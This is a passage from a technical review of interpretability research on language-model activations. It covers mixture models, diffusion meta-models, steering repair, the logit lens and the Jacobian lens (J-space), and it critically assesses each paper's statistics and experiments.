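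Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 million activations per model. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others were broad, covering a theme such as film genres. With more regions, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while most of Llama's remained broad. A concept often spanned several neighbouring regions. A language model classified 61% of the 670 regions examined as sharing a theme with at least one of their three nearest regions.

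The paper states that SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately in all settings, but its table contradicts this. The largest MFA had a lower error than the SAE at layer 18 of Gemma (4.477 against 4.595) and layer 8 of Llama (0.004 against 0.023), and a higher error at the other two layers.

Shafran and colleagues also report that interpretable parts made up 96% of the MFA decompositions, weighted by length, compared with 29% for SAEs. The comparison favours MFA because the test for its offsets was much easier to pass. For SAE features, a language model judged whether an existing description was relevant to the text. For MFA offsets, human annotators judged whether an activation had something in common with its nearest neighbours in the region.

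### Localisation and steering with regions

To test whether the parts of an MFA correspond to variables the model uses, Shafran and colleagues ran two tasks from MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. RAVEL tests whether a method can isolate an attribute of an entity, such as its continent, so that intervening on it changes the model's answer as intended. MCQA does the same for the position of the answer in a multiple-choice question. The table shows accuracy at the best layer. DBM learns from labelled examples which parts of a representation to select, and Shafran and colleagues also used it to select the parts for MFA and the SAEs. DAS learns a whole subspace from labelled examples.

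| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
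| Llama 3.1, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA did better than the SAEs in all eight comparisons, but it had the advantage of being fitted to the benchmark's own training examples. Shafran and colleagues compared these small MFAs, with 25 to 250 regions, against large general-purpose SAEs. It is also unclear whether the regions were responsible for the result. A single factor analyser, which has only one region, scored as well as the mixture on RAVEL. It reached only about 35% on MCQA, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that complex tasks need local regions. But PCA, which also doesn't divide the activations into regions, scored 77.9% and 74.3% on MCQA.

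For steering, they moved the last token's activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

x → (1 − α)x + αμ_k

GPT-4o mini then rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. The median combined score for MFA was about twice that of SAE features in Gemma and a third higher in Llama, except at layer 8. Prompting and a supervised steering method scored higher than MFA. MFA's advantage over SAEs came from the concept ratings. Average fluency at the late layer of Gemma was 0.85 to 0.90 for MFA and 1.00 for SAEs, so moving towards a common region did not make the text more fluent.

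The scores also depend on the type of intervention. In a smaller test at layer 18 of Gemma, centres scored 0.24 and SAE features 0.177 when both used the interpolation above. When both were added to the activation instead, centres scored 0.124 and SAE features 0.195. Centres work better with interpolation because they are locations, while SAE features work better with addition because they are directions.

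Because each method was graded on its own concepts, broad regions such as "film genres" may also have been easier targets than specific SAE features. *MAxBench* (2026), a later benchmark, instead starts from a given concept and selects the region whose average responsibility on examples of that concept is highest relative to other examples.

### Generating activations from noise

An MFA still assumes that activations form Gaussian regions with a fixed number of directions. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) avoids this assumption by training a diffusion model. Such models, best known for generating images, learn to turn random noise into realistic samples step by step.

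Each diffusion model is trained on one billion residual vectors, taken from a middle layer of a Llama model with one or eight billion parameters as it processes web text. It treats every token's vector as a separate sample. The training data exclude the marker at the start of each text, so the diffusion model can't represent the massive activations there. Before training, each coordinate is shifted and rescaled to have mean zero and variance one.

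Training uses a method called flow matching. It takes a real activation z₀, draws a vector ε of standard normal noise and a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

As t rises, the mixture moves from the activation to the noise with constant velocity ε − z₀. A network û receives only z_t and t and learns to predict this velocity by minimising the average of

‖û(z_t, t) − (ε − z₀)‖²

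Many pairs of activation and noise can produce the same z_t, so the best prediction is their average velocity. To generate an activation, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step back to an earlier time t′:

z_t′ = z_t + û(z_t, t)(t′ − t)

With enough steps, this produces samples from the learned distribution. About 20 steps were enough for samples to look like real activations in a plot of the first two principal components.

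The loss fell smoothly with training compute C, measured in arithmetic operations. For the one-billion-parameter Llama, Luo and colleagues fitted

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

The gap to the estimated floor of 0.52 halves with every 60-fold increase in compute. For the largest run, which used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the formula gives 0.76.

The value of 0.76 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the rescaled activations came from a single Gaussian whose covariance has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, the lowest achievable loss per coordinate would be

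(π/2) × (√λ₁ + … + √λ_d)/d

If the coordinates were independent, every eigenvalue would be 1 and the limit would be 1.57. The diffusion model's loss is 0.76, so it has clearly learned how coordinates depend on one another. But a single Gaussian could also reach 0.76 if the average of √λ were 0.48. Luo and colleagues don't report the Gaussian's loss, so we can't tell from the model's loss how much it has learned beyond the covariance.

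### Are the generated activations realistic?

To compare generated and real activations, Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance. For two sets with means m₁ and m₂ and covariances C₁ and C₂, its usual form is

FD = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2))

In one dimension, this distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Because samples are finite, even two sets of real activations have a distance above zero, which serves as a floor.

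| Activations compared with real ones | Parameters | FD, Llama 1B | FD, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (floor) | – | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| SAE reconstructions | 0.1 / 1.0 billion | 1.99 | 6.91 |
| Smallest diffusion model | 0.5 billion | 0.68 | – |
| Largest diffusion model | 3.3 / 3.4 billion | 0.53 | 5.93 |

The diffusion model came closer to the real distribution than the SAE, even though it started from noise and the SAE started from real activations. The difference is large for Llama 1B but much smaller for Llama 8B, where both distances are more than twice the floor. Calling the samples "near-indistinguishable" from real activations therefore fits the two-dimensional plots better than it fits these distances.

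The models also differ in size. The Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances, so samples from a single Gaussian fitted to the Llama 1B activations should score close to the floor of 0.22, better than the diffusion model, even if they filled the centre of every circle. That Gaussian has 2.1 million parameters. The distance can reveal a poor model, but a low value doesn't show that a model has captured curves or clusters.

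Replacing activations in the language model is a more demanding test. Luo and colleagues mixed each activation with noise at t = 0.5, removed the noise with the diffusion model, and put the result back. This raised the loss of Llama 8B by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. If the losses are in nats, perplexity rose by about 5% and 22%. In the version of Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions, which neither method was trained on, the loss increases were 0.086 and 0.222.

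However, the two methods compress the activation differently. For an SAE, naming 50 active features out of 131,072 takes about 640 bits, and their strengths take more. The diffusion model receives all 4,096 coordinates, each mixed with an equal amount of noise. Each noisy coordinate can carry up to half a bit, for a total of up to 2,048 bits. With less noise, the model's reconstruction error would approach zero even if it had learned nothing. The result shows that the model removes noise well, but not that it describes activations better than an SAE at the same level of compression.

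### Repairing a steered vector

The same procedure can make a steered activation more natural:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation, then rescale the coordinates as in training.
2. Mix the result with noise at an intermediate level, usually t = 0.5.
3. Remove the noise in 20 steps and undo the rescaling.

More noise makes it easier for the repair to correct an unnatural vector but also erases more of the intended change. For example, suppose that activations are single numbers, either −1 or 1, and that steering has produced 1.6. At t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.8 + 0.5ε. An ideal model turns it into 1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. The repair corrects the size and keeps the intended sign in 95% of cases, but reverses the sign in the other 5%. At t = 0.8, it would reverse the sign in 34% of cases.

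Luo and colleagues tested the repair on 500 SAE features, vectors for three personality traits, and sentiment steering. In each case, the repaired output expressed the concept more strongly at the same fluency. The repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation, and diffusion models trained with more compute worked better. One unrepaired continuation repeated "I was a very good student", while the repaired version began an ordinary sentence about a childhood story. The published examples of an "evil" persona, however, had a fluency of only 34 out of 100 with or without repair.

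These comparisons don't establish that a full density model is necessary. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes simpler remedies, such as preserving the activation's norm or limiting its component along the steering direction. Unnatural activations also may not be the main cause of disfluent text, and *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) calls them only a possible cause. The later layers of the transformer it describes keep only the strongest entries of a sparse code, which can discard unnatural components without a separate repair. As steering increased, fluency fell more slowly in this model than in an ordinary one.

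In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) trained the same kind of diffusion model on activations from ESM-2, a transformer that processes amino-acid sequences. They steered hydrophobicity, charge and instability, always restoring the activation's original norm. Repairing the steered activations with the diffusion model still made steering much more effective, so in this case the repair did more than correct the norm.

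Repair made individual steered activations look normal under the diffusion model, but this benefit did not last. Hinjos and Urcelay rewrote each protein over 30 rounds, then ran the finished sequences through ESM-2 again. Their activations were no more natural than those from steering without repair, and the proteins were no more likely to fold well. Hinjos and Urcelay attribute this to how much of each sequence they rewrote and to the rewriting method. The result may not carry over to language models, which generate text differently, but it shows why the finished output needs testing as well as the repaired vector.

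### Does a good density model explain anything?

Luo and colleagues argue that the trained diffusion model is valuable in itself, rather than for the activations it generates. Its hidden units, which they call meta-neurons, can serve as features. They tested this on 113 yes/no classification tasks by selecting the single best unit for each. Each score below is an AUC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. The scores in the last two columns use all units together.

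| Features | Best unit, Llama 1B | Best unit, Llama 8B | All units, 1B | All units, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Residual coordinates | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Feed-forward hidden units | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Meta-neurons | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Meta-neurons did best when used singly, but all of them together did no better than the residual vector's own coordinates. This is unsurprising because the diffusion model receives only the activation plus noise and so can't add information about the text, though it does make some concepts easier to read from a single unit.

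Hinjos and Urcelay reached the same conclusion for proteins. Single meta-neurons were better than single SAE features for 104 of 110 biological concepts in the smaller ESM-2 model and 105 in the larger. But a probe on 20 SAE features matched the best meta-neuron for 94 of those 104 concepts and 101 of those 105, so the SAE contained nearly the same information, spread over several features.

A unit that tracks a concept explains little on its own. The largest diffusion model for Llama 1B has about three times as many parameters as Llama 1B, yet it describes only one layer. Researchers would have to interpret the diffusion model's units too, much as they do the language model's. An MFA makes stronger assumptions, but people can inspect each region's centre, its few directions and a list of its typical texts. Neither kind of density model shows what the language model computes from an activation.

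Luo and colleagues also suggest that a high diffusion loss could flag unusual activations, though they didn't test this. Such a detector would miss activations that are unusual only in context, because the model treats tokens independently. If someone replaced half the vectors in an article about money with vectors from an article about rivers, each vector would still look natural alone. The density of the whole text would be the product p(x₁)p(x₂)…p(x_T), which doesn't depend on the vectors' order or whether they belong together. For the same reason, a repaired vector may be natural in general but wrong for its context.

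### Several layers and tokens

Luo and colleagues trained one model on all 16 layers of Llama 1B, with the layer number as an extra input. At the middle layer, its Fréchet distance was 0.66, compared with 0.55 for a model specialised for that layer. One network can therefore cover every layer with some loss of accuracy. However, it models each layer's vector separately, so it can't be used to judge whether a vector at layer 8 plausibly follows a given vector at layer 7.

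*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the token's position and a written description, such as "Be concise and harmless", as inputs. Its flow model learns the distribution p(x | description, layer, position) for three language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. To edit an activation, it runs the flow part of the way back towards noise under a description of the current behaviour, then forward again under a description of the desired behaviour. This reversible calculation replaces the random noise used in the earlier repair. In tests of personality traits, UniSteer had the highest trait scores in all three models among sufficiently coherent outputs.

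The same model can classify activations. It runs each activation backward and then forward through the flow under each candidate description, and assigns the description with the smallest reconstruction error. But an exact flow would return every activation to its starting point under any description, so the error would always be zero. The differences in error must come from using a finite number of steps, and their size may depend on how the calculation is set up.

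UniSteer still models one vector at a time, even though it takes position into account. The temporal SAEs described earlier do use preceding activations, but they don't estimate a density. A density for a whole text would have to condition each vector on those before it:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) … p(x_T | x₁, …, x_(T−1))

The exact joint distribution over a sequence of activation vectors is discrete. Once the preceding text is fixed, the next token determines the next vector, so in Llama 3.1 8B that vector can take at most about 128,000 values, one for each token in the vocabulary. Running the language model on real text produces perfect samples of whole sequences, so a learned joint density would be useful mainly for judging and repairing activation sequences that no text produces. For those, it would need a measure of how far a sequence can be from a real one and still count as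 natural.

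## Which part of the activation does the model use?

A statistical model of how activations are distributed doesn't show which differences between them affect the output. To find those, an analyst has to distinguish where activations vary most, what a probe can decode from them, and what changes the output when edited, because these can be completely different.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 10 for English text and −10 for French, and the second is 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The model answers "yes" if the second coordinate is positive and "no" if it is negative. The first coordinate accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%, and a probe on it identifies the language perfectly, but switching its sign never changes the answer. PCA with one component would keep the first coordinate and discard the second, which determines the answer.

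The kind of edit matters too. If the analyst sets the first coordinate to zero instead of switching its sign, the vector's length falls from about 10 to 1. RMSNorm then makes the second coordinate ten times as large, so the model gives the same answer with a much higher score. The edit changes the output even though the model doesn't use the language. Similarly, zeroing massive activations in a real model changes its output, although they carry almost no information about the text.

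### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, relates an intermediate activation to the output as if the remaining layers did nothing. It applies the final normalisation and the last matrix U directly to a residual vector from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(U · RMSNorm(h))

The logit lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Each row u_w of the unembedding matrix U is the output direction of one token w. Blocks add to the stream, so much of what an intermediate layer contains is still there at the end, and the logit lens works well in late layers. It fails if a middle layer keeps a concept along one direction and later blocks move it to another. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists known problems with the method: it is unreliable in early layers, is biased towards certain tokens, and fails entirely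 on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

### The prediction direction

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, uses the same matrix to define a prediction direction for each prompt. This direction is the row u_w of the token that the model finally predicts, scaled to length 1. It stays fixed across layers, even where the model has not yet settled on that token. Guda recorded the last token's vectors in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and measured the angle between this direction and the main axes of variance across prompts.

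The table gives the angles, averaged over layers and ten instruction-tuned models. A random direction in d dimensions has an average squared cosine of k/d with a k-dimensional subspace. The last column uses this baseline to convert each angle to a value of k, with d = 4,096.

| Prompts | Angle | Cosine | Subspace dimensions that give this angle by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with one-token answers | 83.8° | 0.108 | 48 |
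| Story openings | 86.7° | 0.058 | 14 |
| Mixed languages, code and mathematics | 85.8° | 0.073 | 22 |

Chance explains the near-right angles just as well as Guda's interpretation, which is that models keep the prediction away from the directions in which their activations vary most, so that the two don't interfere. A random direction makes an angle of about 89.3 degrees with any single axis. If the reported figures are averages over single axes, the prediction direction is closer to those axes than a random direction would be. If they are angles to a subspace of a few dozen axes, they are about what chance would produce. Evidence of separation would require angles larger than those expected by chance.

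At the last layer, the angle on the questions falls to about 73 degrees. A random direction would need a subspace of 350 dimensions to make an angle that small, but the 224 prompts can span at most 224 dimensions. So the main axes at this layer do contain part of the prediction.

The prompts also limit what the study can show about how many dimensions prediction uses. After removing the prediction direction from each vector, Guda applies PCA and divides the rest into D (the first few components), S (the next few) and F (everything else). The participation ratio of D averaged 4.0 on the questions and 13.6 on the story openings, and it did not grow with d, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. Guda concludes that models of any size predict through a narrow interface. But the questions were only 14 items, each in 16 wordings produced by toggling four features, so their vectors might vary in just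 a few directions in any model. The results support comparisons between models on the same prompts, but not an estimate of how many dimensions prediction needs in ordinary text.

The subtraction may also explain why, in F, prompts from the same group usually pointed in less similar directions than prompts from different groups. If D and S absorb whatever the four prompts in a group have in common, the four remainders sum to about zero. Their average cosine with one another is then about −1/3 if their lengths are similar, while the average between groups is about 0. A component common to all prompts would raise both averages without changing their order. Guda instead suggests that F compensates for differences elsewhere, so that related prompts can still lead to similar outputs.

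To test whether the prediction direction adds anything to ordinary PCA, Guda compared the division with a control of the same rank, ordered by variance alone. Guda measured clustering in each part as the average distance to a point's eighth-nearest neighbour divided by the average distance between all points. Clustering weakened from D to S to F. The control reproduced 80% of this decline on the questions, 71% on the story openings and 46% on the mixed prompts. Using the same rank for every model changed these figures by at most 0.04.

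The control also divides the components differently, so, as Guda acknowledges, it does not isolate the contribution of the prediction direction. That contribution may be small, since removing a direction almost perpendicular to the main axes should hardly change those axes. A better control would use the same procedure with the output direction of an unrelated token.

Guda also rotated these parts at every step of generation. When he rotated D, the continuation of a story first changed after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 5.6 for S. Rotating a random 12-dimensional subspace had less effect than either. However, D has more variance than S by construction, and a random 12-dimensional subspace contains only about 0.3% of a vector's squared length when d is 4,096. Rotating D therefore moves the activation much farther than the other rotations do. The experiment shows that high-variance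 directions can affect the output, but not that they do so because of their relation to the prediction.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic define directions by their effect on the output instead of by variance. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects the logit lens for what later layers do on average:

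1. Run the model on a text and take the residual vector h of one token at one layer. Compute how a tiny change in each coordinate of h would change each coordinate of the final residual vector, both at that token and at every later one. For each pair of tokens, the answers form a d × d matrix, the Jacobian.
2. Average these matrices over token pairs and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix J per layer.
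3. For each token w in the vocabulary, compute v_w = Jᵀu_w, its J-lens vector at that layer.
4. To read an activation, compute softmax(U · RMSNorm(Jh)) and list the tokens with the highest scores.

When J is the identity matrix, step 4 is the logit lens. The two lenses differ if, for example, the activation is (h₁, h₂) and a later block adds twice the first coordinate to the second. The final vector is then (h₁, 2h₁ + h₂), and a token with output direction (0, 1) has the J-lens vector (2, 1). For the activation (1, 0), the logit lens gives this token a score of 0, while the J-lens gives 2 before normalisation, which is the score the token will receive.

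*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that v_w is exactly the direction in which a small push raises the token's score fastest on average, as long as effects are linear. This average can hide strong effects. If a push raises a token's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average effect is zero and the lens misses it. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) therefore describes each J-lens vector as a mixture of directions whose effects are coherent across contexts, weighted by how strong those effects are and how well they match the token's output direction.

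Some pairs of tokens also matter much more than others. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the large Jacobians are mostly where a token affects its own output and at a few specific positions, and treated the remaining pairs as noise. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried using only a token's effect on its own output, or only its effects on later tokens, and got fairly similar results.

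They compared the J-lens with the logit lens and with the tuned lens, which fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. One prompt required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of Mars, without naming it, to reach the answer "red". With layer depth scaled from 0 to 100, the tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onwards. The J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it returned only fragments of words.

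On ordinary text, the tuned lens predicted the next token best and the J-lens worst. But on questions with an unstated intermediate step, removing the J-lens direction for that step changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses. So the lens that best predicted the output was not the best at identifying what the model used to produce it.

### J-space and its share of the variance

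A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can span the whole stream, and sums of enough of them could reproduce any activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define J-space by a limit on their number. It contains every vector of the form

c₁v₁ + … + c_k v_k, with all cᵢ ≥ 0

where v₁ to v_k are any k J-lens vectors and k is usually at most 25. J-space is not a flat subspace. With the two vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and k = 1, for instance, it consists of two rays. The activation (1, 1) lies on neither, and the nearest point on a ray captures half its squared length.

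In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens vectors reconstructed activations no better than random directions did. From about layer 38 to layer 92, around 25 vectors per token exceeded that baseline. Their share of the variance differed between the five layers measured in this range but never exceeded 10% after the baseline was subtracted. In the last few layers, the lens mostly returns the next token.

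The subtraction matters because, with so many directions to choose from, even random ones can capture part of a vector. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the best 25 of 128,000 random directions would capture nearly a tenth of a random vector's squared length.

For single concepts, too, the share of variance can't establish that the J-space part is special. The researchers represented a concept by the mean activation before a reply to "Tell me about" that concept, minus the mean for 100 other concepts. Sixteen J-lens vectors captured 6% to 7% of this representation. By the estimate above, 16 random directions could capture about 6%, although Claude's width isn't public and a wider residual stream would lower that figure.

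Interventions can show which part of an activation the model uses. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing the J-space parts of the activations with those for another item put that item among Claude's top five choices in 59% of trials. Swapping the other parts did so in 5%, with all changes scaled to the same size. The method partly guarantees this result, because it selects J-lens vectors for their effect on words. A harder test is whether the model also uses these vectors for steps it never puts into words.

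### Changing an unspoken step

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant" and the answer changed from 8 to 6. To make such a swap, they put the two J-lens vectors into the columns of a matrix V, compute the coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and replace h with

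h + V(c′ − c)

where c′ contains the same two numbers in the opposite order. Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays the same.

On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" vector might have contained some of the answer "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. The direct swap worked only from later layers on, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has the answer.

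Another experiment used probes built without the J-lens. Each probe was the mean activation over prompts that imply the same intermediate concept in different ways, minus the mean over all such concepts. J-space contained about 10% to 15% of a probe's variance.

| Part of the probe swapped | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| J-space part | 61% |
| The rest | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

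So the larger part had a smaller effect, and most of that effect came through J-space in later layers. This is the best evidence that a part's share of the variance differs from how much a real model uses it, because the concept vectors came from ordinary averages. The experiment also measured an answer that depended on the concept, rather than whether the model named the concept.

A small component can have a large effect if later blocks respond strongly to it. In the middle layers, feed-forward blocks amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. A component with 1% of the squared length has a tenth of the length, so a tenfold gain would give it about the same effect as the rest of the activation. This comparison is rough because the researchers fed each direction to the block alone, and the gain may differ in a real activation.

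### What survives without J-space

To test J-space as a whole, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the edit would not simply delete the answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero. The edited Sonnet 4.5 also scored well below Haiku 4.5 on analogies, translation, summaries and trivia questions. But it still did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment, grammatical judgements and finding answers in a passage. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less when it could write out its steps.

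They conclude that the model uses J-space for flexible reasoning but does not need it for routine processing. The results also fit a simpler description. Most of the tasks the model could still do after the removal ask it to choose or copy an answer, while most of those it failed ask it to produce its own words. The removal spared likely next tokens but not words the model may have been preparing for later, so some failures could come from losing those words.

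Experiments that use the same information in different tasks avoid this problem. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed Claude's answer about the passage's language and its choice of a famous author in that language. But Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Character counts gave a similar result. When Claude only had to wrap lines at the right width, numbers were absent from the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When asked for the line's length, Claude answered 46 without the swap and 65 with it. A model can therefore represent a count accurately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does on the curve, and use it without J-space.

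The model also uses the other 90% or more of the variance. Guda's part F, like the complement of J-space, contains most of the stream's dimensions, though the two are not the same. When he scrambled F once at an early layer, only 6% of continuations stayed the same, and most of the changed ones were still coherent.

### How much the lens can miss

J-lens vectors exist only for single tokens. "Blackmail" appears in the J-lens as "black", and some concepts may have no recognisable token at all. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore also tried a template lens, which builds a vector for a word of any length from activations x just before that word would occur:

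t_w = (C + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the mean activation before the word, μ and C are the overall mean and covariance, and λ is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. Stein's lemma would link this formula to the J-lens if activations were normally distributed and the word's probability g depended only on the activation x, because the average gradient of g would then equal C⁻¹ times the average of g(x)(x − μ). Neither condition holds exactly. The template lens handled longer words better, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes gave the final answer instead of an intermediate step.

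The early layers may also appear empty because of the method, since an averaged linear map may miss content that far from the output. But one test without the lens suggests a change at the same depth. When the researchers fed Claude mixtures of two countries' embeddings, early activations moved smoothly from one country to the other as the mixture changed, but from about layer 38 they switched abruptly.

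Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compare J-space to the global workspace, a theory of conscious access in the brain, but take no position on subjective experience.

Their causal results come from Claude models, whose weights are not public, but they released code for applying the lens to open-weight models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports that these spaces match approximately between language and vision models after a rotation. This match makes it less likely that the geometry is unique to Claude, but it doesn't test whether other models use it to reason. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the lens to models that run the same layers repeatedly, and suggests that a failure of the lens on these models may reveal something about their architecture.

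### Scoring a description by its effects

If J-space holds less than 10% of the variance, a method can explain 90% of the variance and still miss J-space entirely. SAEs often leave a quarter of the variance unexplained, and the fraction they explain does not show whether the rest is noise or a reasoning step that the model does not write out. This is also true of principal components, regional models and any other description fitted by squared error.

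One remedy is to weight errors by their average effect on the output. Instead of ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstruction, the score would be

‖J(h − ĥ)‖²

In the example with two languages, suppose J passes on only the second coordinate. A description that keeps only the first coordinate then has an ordinary error of 1% but loses all the variance that J passes on, while one that keeps only the second has an ordinary error of 99% but loses none of that variance. This score misses whatever J misses, including effects that cancel across contexts, so it can supplement an intervention but not replace one.

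The usual test, which puts ĥ back into the model and measures the loss on ordinary text, can also miss a serious failure. Removing the active J-lens vectors disturbed most next-token predictions in ordinary documents far less than it disturbed answers that needed an unstated step. Tests of a reconstruction should therefore also include questions that need such a step and whose intermediate concept is known in advance. Swapping that concept for another within ĥ can then show whether it is still there and still changes the answer.
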